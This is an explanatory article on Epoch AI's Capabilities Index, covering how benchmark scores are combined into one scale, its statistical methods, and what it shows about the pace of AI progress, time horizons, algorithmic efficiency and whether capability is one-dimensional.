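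Other researchers set the scale differently. Zhu gives GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts the ECI to computer science research tasks, with the model Kimi K2.7 at 0 and 10 points for each unit of log-odds.

Epoch AI anchors the ECI to two models instead of a benchmark. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value follows from

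ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

In Ho and colleagues' estimates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 (high) has 2.65, so one of their units equals about 24 ECI points. This conversion gives GPT-4 an ECI of 125.0, compared with 125.7 in Epoch AI's table, which comes from a separate fit to somewhat different data. Slopes shrink by the same factor, so WinoGrande's slope of 1 becomes about 0.04 per ECI point.

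Zhu pays more attention than Ho and colleagues to how old benchmarks connect to new ones. Zhu first fits ten anchor benchmarks alone, then holds their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. Each anchor needs at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and at least ten from later models, whose scores must still be well spread out. Fixing the anchors prevents new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, but Zhu notes that any fault in an anchor affects every other estimate.

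### Why saturated scores hardly move the estimate

A stitched scale includes many scores close to 0% or 100%, and it would be a poor scale if they had much influence. They have little influence in a least-squares fit because the predicted score s changes with capability at the rate α·s(1−s), which is close to zero at both ends of the range. Adjusting a capability estimate therefore barely changes these predictions, so it can't do much to reduce their error.

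Suppose model C also takes the easy test and scores 95% instead of the expected 99.2%. That score alone would imply a capability of 2.94, far below the current estimate of 4.80. But if we keep the difficulties fixed and refit C to both scores by least squares, its capability falls by only 0.006. In general, the weight of a score s is proportional to the square of α·s(1−s), where α is the benchmark's steepness, so on two equally steep benchmarks, a score near 99% counts about 1/640 as much as a score near 50%.

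As a result, each model's position on the scale depends mostly on the benchmarks that match its level of capability. As models improve, old benchmarks have less influence on the positions of new models, so nobody has to remove them. They still determine the positions of older models.

Least squares may give too little weight to misses near a benchmark's ceiling. On a 200-item test, a model with an expected score of 99.2% would almost never score 95% by chance, so that result suggests a problem with the estimate, the test or the setup. Least squares gives this miss of about 4 points the same weight as a 4-point miss in the middle of the score range, where a miss of that size is ordinary.

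Zhu's scale has the opposite problem, because it makes scores near the ceiling look more precise than they can be. Zhu fits a straight line to the log-odds and assumes that they scatter equally widely around it at every level, with a standard deviation of 0.449. That corresponds to 11 percentage points at a score of 50% but only 0.4 points at 99%. On a 200-item test, the choice of questions alone produces an error of 0.7 points at 99%.

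### How Epoch AI now calculates the ECI

A September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's list of included benchmarks covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' own reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. Developers may publish only their best results. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its own runs and the outside leaderboards reduce this bias because they include unflattering scores too.

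Epoch AI uses at most one score per model on each benchmark. If it has results for several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, it takes the highest, because it wants to measure the upper end of what the model can do. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck, so models with results at many settings get a small advantage. Epoch AI leaves out models from before 2023 because it has too little data on them.

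A model also needs at least four scores, and under Epoch AI's current rules, at least four must lie between 10% and 90% after the correction for floors and ceilings. The stricter rule makes sense because four saturated scores of 99% would be almost no help in estimating how capable a model is. A model that qualifies keeps its other scores too.

Epoch AI used least squares until late 2026, when it switched to a Bayesian model. Its stated reasons were better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly. Epoch AI's staff page for Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads work on the index, lists a November 4, 2026 report on the switch.

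Least squares finds the one set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits the data. A Bayesian fit produces thousands of sets, called draws, which appear about in proportion to how plausible they are given the data and the starting assumptions. Epoch AI publishes the average of a model's capability over the draws and a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To compare two models, an analyst can count the draws in which one is ahead. A model that is ahead in 90% of the draws has a 90% probability of being more capable, as long as the statistical model is right.

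The starting assumptions, or priors, for capability and difficulty are weak: before the scores are taken into account, every value between −50 and 50 on the internal scale is equally likely. The priors for the slopes influence the estimates more. Epoch AI estimates from the data how much slopes vary between benchmarks, and a benchmark with few scores gets a slope close to a typical one unless its scores indicate a different one.

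### The noise in a score

The Bayesian fit also needs a rule for how far actual scores scatter around the expected score μ. Epoch AI uses a Beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1. A Beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and its variance is

ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)).

Epoch AI sets a = μk and b = (1 − μ)k, where k = (1 − 4σ_b²)/(4σ_b²). Here σ_b is the benchmark's noise level, not the logistic function. Since a + b = k, the mean is μ, as it should be. The variance simplifies to μ(1−μ)/(k + 1). Because k + 1 = 1/(4σ_b²), this equals 4σ_b²·μ(1−μ), and the standard deviation is

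2σ_b√(μ(1−μ)).

At an expected score of 50%, the square root is 0.5, so the standard deviation is σ_b. The standard deviation shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If σ_b is 0.1, which is about where Epoch AI's priors are centred, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90%, 2.8 points at 98% and 1.4 points at 99.5%.

The formula has the same form as the binomial error √(s(1−s)/n), with 1/(4σ_b²) in place of the number of items n. A noise level of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a test with 25 items. Most benchmarks have many more items, so at a noise level of 0.1, most of the noise would come from other sources, such as differences in setup and models' special strengths. Epoch AI lets the noise level differ between benchmarks, and a benchmark whose scores scatter widely around its curve has less influence on the results.

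The new noise rule gives scores near the floor and ceiling more weight than least squares did. With a noise level of 0.1, a score near 99% carries about a sixth as much information about capability as one near 50%, by the Fisher information of the Beta distribution, compared with about 1/640 under least squares. An unexpected miss near the ceiling is a warning sign, and the new rule gives it more weight. The rule also makes the index more sensitive to errors in the assumed ceiling. If 3% of a benchmark's items are faulty and nobody has noticed, a perfect model will score about 97%, which the fit will convert to log-odds of 3.5. A Beta distribution can't handle scores of exactly 0% and 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting.

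Epoch AI converts each draw to the ECI scale separately, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every draw. These two anchors have no error bars because Epoch AI measures all other models relative to them, not because it knows their capabilities exactly. An error in the estimated distance between the anchors matters more for models far from both. GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 in September 2026, 36 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the true distance between the anchors were 5% larger than estimated, Astra's ECI would be 164.3.

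### Turning an ECI value back into scores

An ECI value means nothing on its own. To interpret it, we can put it into a benchmark's curve and read off the expected score. WeirdML and ARC-AGI share a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so for a model with an ECI of 166, like Astra, the expected scores are

σ(0.08 × (166 − 145.4)) = 84% on WeirdML, and

σ(0.21 × (166 − 145.4)) = 99% on ARC-AGI.

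The second figure is close to the 97.5% to 98.5% that OpenAI lists for five leading models on ARC-AGI's first version.

To convert these corrected scores to raw scores, an analyst has to reverse Epoch AI's correction for floors and ceilings. On a four-option test without faulty items, where random guessing scores 25% on average, a corrected score of 80% is a raw score of 85%. On the first version of FrontierMath's main part, where the ceiling was 57%, a corrected score of 50% is a raw score of 28.5%.

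The calculation also works backwards, so a score s implies an ECI of D + ln(s/(1−s))/α. A score of 70% on ARC-AGI implies an ECI of 149.4, while the same score on WeirdML implies 156.0. If a model scores 70% on both, no single ECI fits exactly. A least-squares fit that weights both scores equally gives an ECI of 150.6, with expected scores of 75% on ARC-AGI and 60% on WeirdML. This estimate is much closer to the value implied by ARC-AGI because the expected score on ARC-AGI changes faster with ECI.

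Models often miss their expected scores by a lot. In Epoch AI's table for the three mathematics tests, seven model versions with an OTIS score have an ECI between 139.9 and 140.9. Their OTIS scores range from 60% for Claude Opus 4 to 78% for Grok-3 mini. Lower on the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 nano are 0.1 ECI points apart but score 7% and 29%. Epoch AI's 90% band around an expected score shows how uncertain the average is for models at that level, so individual models can easily fall outside it.

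### What the distances mean

In the statistical model behind ECI, a gain of x points multiplies an AI model's odds of success on a benchmark by e^(αx), where α depends on the benchmark. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds by 8.2 on ARC-AGI and by 2.2 on WeirdML, whatever the AI model's starting score. In this sense, Epoch AI calls the scale linear and regards a step from 100 to 110 as equal, in theory, to one from 140 to 150. Like Elo ratings, the scale has no maximum.

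Whether the scale's steps are equal depends on the logistic curve and on the links between benchmarks, so it is less certain than the ranking of models. Zhu tested this by leaving out six of the ten anchors, which showed signs that their test questions had leaked into training data. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But the gaps between models changed enough to reduce the estimated yearly fall in log prices by 0.40 or more under two of Zhu's three methods for handling measurement error.

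A step on the ECI scale also doesn't correspond to anything outside the benchmarks. The time horizon ties ability to the length of a task, which people can interpret directly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* cites the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier example of this approach. The lack of such a link makes the ECI harder to interpret but allows it to combine many kinds of benchmark.

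Old ECI values can also change, because Epoch AI estimates everything together. A new benchmark or new scores can shift the value of a model that nobody has retested. Analysts comparing models or drawing a trend should therefore take all the values from the same version of the index. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to the public code, so researchers can rerun the fit with their own choice of benchmarks.

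## What does the combined scale show about the pace of AI progress?

On the combined scale, frontier models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as before. The scale's unit is arbitrary, so a rate such as 14 points a year means little by itself. Epoch AI advises readers to look at changes in the rate instead.

### The change of pace in 2024

Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through the models that set a record on release. As of late 2025, the line rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Each year's rise is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (high), or 13 ECI points.

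They then fitted a line that could bend once, with the date of the bend set by the fit. The bend fell in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar change in ECI data going back to December 2021, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 after. ECI estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less reliable than the later one.

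In a newer analysis of scores up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for non-reasoning models rises by 6.

| Analysis | Slower pace (ECI points a year) | Faster pace (ECI points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 8.4, before April 2024 | 16.4, after April 2024 | 1.95 |
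| Epoch AI, data from December 2021 | 8, before April 2024 | 15, after April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6, non-reasoning models | 14, reasoning models | 2.3 |

These analyses share much of their data, so they don't confirm each other independently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides a partly separate check because it measures time horizons with its own tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite METR's own estimate that the doubling time fell from 7 months to 4 in 2024, a 1.75-fold speed-up.

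*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that the two measures corroborate each other. Designers build benchmarks with current models in mind, so a shared flaw could make both trends change slope at the same time.

### Did reasoning models cause it?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, and repeated this with later dates. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. In the September 2026 fit, the initial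 jump is 4.7 ECI points, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so it is unclear from the data whether the pace jumped once to a new steady level or is still rising.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check.

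The dates don't fit the explanation perfectly either. The break in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that several non-reasoning models lie on METR's faster trend.

Epoch AI's table shows something similar. The non-reasoning record rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 128.8 for GPT-4o in May 2024, a pace of 2.2 points a year. GPT-4.5 raised it to 137.6 by February 2025, a pace of 11 points a year. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the first pace could be well off, but progress in non-reasoning models probably sped up too. The single figure of 6 points a year doesn't show this change. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer around the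 same time, and the trend lines can't separate these causes.

### Extrapolations and the current record

A straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Ho and colleagues chose that date because it was close to the worst case for such a forecast, with reasoning models about to appear. In their data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

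The paper's forecast extends the trend of 0.55 units a year forward from late 2025. The table shows that line, starting at GPT-5 and converted to ECI points, alongside later records.

| Model | Released | Forecast ECI | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.5 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 164–165 | 169 |
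| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 166.5 | 174 |

The forecast was only slightly too low until mid-2026, but the last two records are well above it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. Even at 0.67 units a year, the top of Ho and colleagues' interval, the frontier would have reached only 170 by then.

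Epoch AI's newer trend for reasoning models gives a score of 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. If the trend still holds, a new record should reach or exceed the upper limit only about one time in twenty. Fable 5.2's score is therefore a hint of faster progress, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point".

Scores can also change after they are published. Epoch AI's switch to a Bayesian method changed them by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Lee gave Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and that score later rose to 169. At 14 points a year, the 3-point revision equals about two and a half months of progress.

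The lead now changes often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, no later model has led the ECI for much more than three months. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some of these changes are too small to be sure of. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Claude 3 Opus is 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4, but each score has an error margin of several points.

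In October, shortly before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of one another, less than three months of progress at the recent pace. The Bayesian method gives a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1.

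### From capability to hours of work

Ho and colleagues make the scale more concrete by relating it to METR's time horizon at 50% success. For a capability C in their units, they estimate

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The combined scale predicted time horizons of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 (C = 1.60), 46 minutes for o1 (C = 2.28) and 3.0 hours for GPT-5 (C = 2.65). It predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, with an R² of 0.85.

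The time horizon doubles whenever C rises by ln(2)/3.69, or 0.19 units. That is about 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points that Epoch AI gives as a rule of thumb. At 0.55 units a year, the doubling time is

12 × ln(2)/(3.69 × 0.55) = 4.1 months.

Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of "around 5 months" in their main text, but in a footnote to that sentence they work through the same calculation and get about 4. A doubling time of 5 months would match a growth rate of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of their interval. The formula gives 6.4 months for the period before April 2024 and 3.3 months for the period after, close to METR's 7 and 4.

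Forecasts in hours are much less certain than forecasts in capability units, because an error of 0.1 units changes the time horizon by 45%. Ho and colleagues expect a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. For a capability of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The 17 weeks appear to be calendar weeks, calculated from a forecast slightly above 4.4. A person working 40 hours a week would need well over a year for a task of that length.

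The formula is based on models with time horizons of a few hours at most, so applying it to today's models is an extrapolation. The formula gives Claude Fable 5.2 a time horizon of about 124 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 5 ECI points instead of every 4.5, the estimate drops to 84 hours.

### Naam's objection

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such figures greatly overstate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at their internal tasks. By Naam's reading, models reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for failures caused by ambiguous tasks, unsolvable tasks or faulty tools. At the same 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and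 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers measure human working time. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If company staff estimate how long the work would take an expert, a full tenfold correction would shrink the two gaps to about fourfold and threefold. But ten is the top of the range, so the real correction may be smaller.

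The gap remains at 50% success, so the high bar of 80% doesn't explain it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents' time horizon at 50% success was therefore probably a little under three hours. Ho and colleagues' formula gives about 57 hours for a model with GPT-6 Astra's ECI, roughly 20 times as long.

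Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work also support Naam on this point. Its researchers gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, with about as much background as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and worst on open-ended work such as designing informative experiments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of the six models tested, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard for an employee.

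The objection applies to the conversion into hours more than to the ECI, which only summarises benchmark scores. If the gap stayed constant at 33-fold, or about five doublings, performance on real work would trail the benchmark estimate by about 20 months but improve at the same pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, the combined scale overstates both the level of performance on real work and the pace of progress. Four months at one company is a short record, though, and OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23% since March.

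### How much comes from better algorithms?

Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power or by using that power more efficiently. Ho and colleagues call the second kind of gain algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same capability. They assume that

C = k·ln(F) + b,

where F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, k is the effect of compute on capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms. For a fixed capability, the compute required is F = e^((C − b)/k). If b rises by Δb in a year, the required compute falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

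Developers usually increase compute and improve their algorithms at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that share one training recipe but differ in compute. They had enough data for three families, each with four Meta models. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points. With this k, the b of frontier models rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

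The estimate depends heavily on which family supplies k.

| Model family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in required compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7 to 50) |

Together, the intervals range from 1, which means no algorithmic progress, to 50. A lower k raises the estimate because it both increases the share of the observed gain attributed to algorithms and makes each unit of gain equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

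If the central estimate is right, better algorithms account for a little over half of the 0.55 units the frontier gains each year. Gaining the other 0.25 units would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold every year. Across the three families, however, the estimated contribution of algorithms ranges from about 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or a fifth to nine tenths of the total.

The equation also assumes that k is the same for small and large training runs, an assumption that Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test. F leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions, so the equation counts the gains that reasoning models make by working longer on each problem as better algorithms.

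### Could the scale reveal a new acceleration?

Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true pace. They made capability accelerate at a chosen date while new benchmarks got harder at a steady rate, and generated scores from the two trends. They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models' estimates. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was steep enough relative to the slope before it.

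With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which grew 4.1-fold on average as noise rose from half the baseline level to four times the baseline. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and an eightfold speed-up took slightly longer to detect than a fourfold one.

The method is also prone to false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method never misses a real doubling, the probability that an alarm is correct is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as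 proof.

On real data, the method found an acceleration in April 2024, but the ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2. The evidence for it is now much stronger than one such test could provide, because frontier models kept improving at the faster pace through 2025 and 2026.

### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic uses this kind of test to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. It introduced the method in April 2026 in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a document on the model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method, using scores that cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the internal and public scores, so values on the Anthropic ECI (AECI) aren't comparable with those on the public index.

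Anthropic fitted a two-part line to its own record-setting models and placed the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the system card, lists the slopes:

| Position of the bend | Earlier slope (AECI points a year) | Later slope (AECI points a year) | Ratio |
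|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 is the least reliable, because Mythos Preview is the only model after that bend and came out only about two months after Opus 4.6. Its score is also uncertain, since most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic repeated the analysis without certain groups of benchmarks and models, and refitted the index at each earlier release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score.

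The slope doesn't show what caused the bend. Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress, and gave four reasons:

- Staff who made the main advances said in interviews that they had done so without significant help from AI. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence but published no details, because the research is sensitive.
- Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute.
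- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also requires compute. Anthropic calculated that productivity would have to rise about ten times more than that to double the pace of progress.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution turned out to be exaggerated when Anthropic followed them up.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back near the old trend of 13.6 AECI points a year. It was 1.0 points above that trend, according to Anthropic's figures quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post on Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. This doesn't show that the acceleration had ended, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and so didn't advance the frontier.

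METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and reached a different conclusion about the cause. According to Naam, METR estimates that the company's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic had METR redact some of the evidence, so outsiders can't fully check its analysis. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think much of the speed-up probably came from faster growth in spending and other resources, though they don't settle how much AI contributed.

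## Can AI capability be described by a single number?

On the combined scale, Ho and colleagues give each model one number for its capability and assume that this number predicts the model's score on every benchmark, apart from noise. They acknowledge that this is false, since one model can be better at coding and another at reading images. They assumed it anyway because stitching was largely untested and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would give informative results.

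The assumption that a single number describes AI capability leads to two testable predictions. First, every benchmark should rank models in the same order, except where noise reverses two close scores. Second, the differences between a model's actual and expected scores should be unrelated across benchmarks. For example, a model that beats its expected score on one coding test should be no more likely than any other model to do so on the next. Some violations are certain, so the important questions are how large they are and whether describing each model with more numbers would predict scores much better.

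### How well one number fits

Models that rank high on one benchmark usually rank high on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The correlation is partly due to comparing models of very different ages. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, would score below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

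Ho and colleagues' fit predicts models' scores, not just their order. Its R², the share of the variation in scores it explains, averages 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Some of this agreement arises because the fit was made using these same scores, with few scores for each unknown being estimated.

Principal components analysis looks for a dominant dimension without assuming an S-curve. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component captures a share of

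(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

of the total variance. For ten benchmarks, that is 10% if they are unrelated, 55% if r is 0.5 and 100% if they agree perfectly.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 among the main benchmarks, so the component is close to a plain average of the scores. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise. Epoch AI filled in each model's missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

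### Claude's uneven profile

The second component gives positive weight to tests in which a model acts as an agent, for example by doing office work or operating a computer. It gives negative weight to two visual tests and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-ranking models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness".

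Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the gaps between predicted and actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. If a single number described capability, these gaps would not depend on the developer and the subject. Ho and colleagues treat the pattern as weak evidence that companies train their models for different things.

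Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general ECI and re-estimates every model's capability from its scores in that field alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with an ECI of 160. Epoch AI fits the cybersecurity index separately, with 34 extra benchmarks, because the general index includes almost no benchmarks on that subject.

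In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Epoch AI found that most generations of Claude scored higher on the software engineering index than on the general ECI, and lower on the mathematics index. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general ECI.

These indices can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering. If models gain 14 ECI points in a year while their log-odds rise by 2.8 on mathematics benchmarks and 1.4 on coding benchmarks, the general fit gives the mathematics benchmarks a slope of 0.2 and the coding benchmarks 0.1. Each field's index then divides the gain in log-odds by the slope, so both indices rise by 14 points. Epoch AI also ties every index to the same two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so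 the gain between them is 20 points in every field. The indices can show a one-off jump, or one developer's models catching up with the rest in a field.

### Why do scores rise together?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant first component, and both would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

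Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for it. Other evidence suggests that skills do carry over. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test, models also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI still regards the question as open.

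Whether AI models have one general ability or many separate ones matters for forecasts. If abilities are separate, a rising ECI depends on continued investment in every field and is weak evidence of progress on tasks that developers have ignored. Benchmark gains would be better evidence of progress on those tasks if one general ability drove performance across tasks.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

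*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether economic benchmarks, which cover paid professional work, measure anything that general benchmarks miss. The data came from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model under the same conditions. The July 2026 snapshot included 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and 96 of them had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line.

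Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and used factor analysis, which is similar to principal components analysis but considers only the variation that benchmarks share.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | Met: 74.5% |
| The main factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30 | Met: 0.505 |
| Adjusting for release date shrinks its share | A drop of at least 15 points | Missed: 14.9 points |
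| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor after adjusting for date | Missed: none found |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | 95% interval above zero | Met: error falls by 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) |

The last two results seem to conflict. For the prediction test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%, which reduced the squared error by about a sixth. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average. A single number therefore misses something that isn't specific to economic tasks.

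The test for a separate factor did not find this extra structure partly because its threshold is so high. The 12 benchmarks have 12 units of variance in total. The first factor accounts for 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for all the others. The second accounts for 0.91, but the test requires 1.57, the level that random data might reach by chance. To pass, the second factor would have needed to account for nearly two thirds of the remaining variance.

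The prediction result holds for linear methods, which predicted best, but reverses for methods based on decision trees. Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks as predictors, so the test can't show whether economic benchmarks as a group add information.

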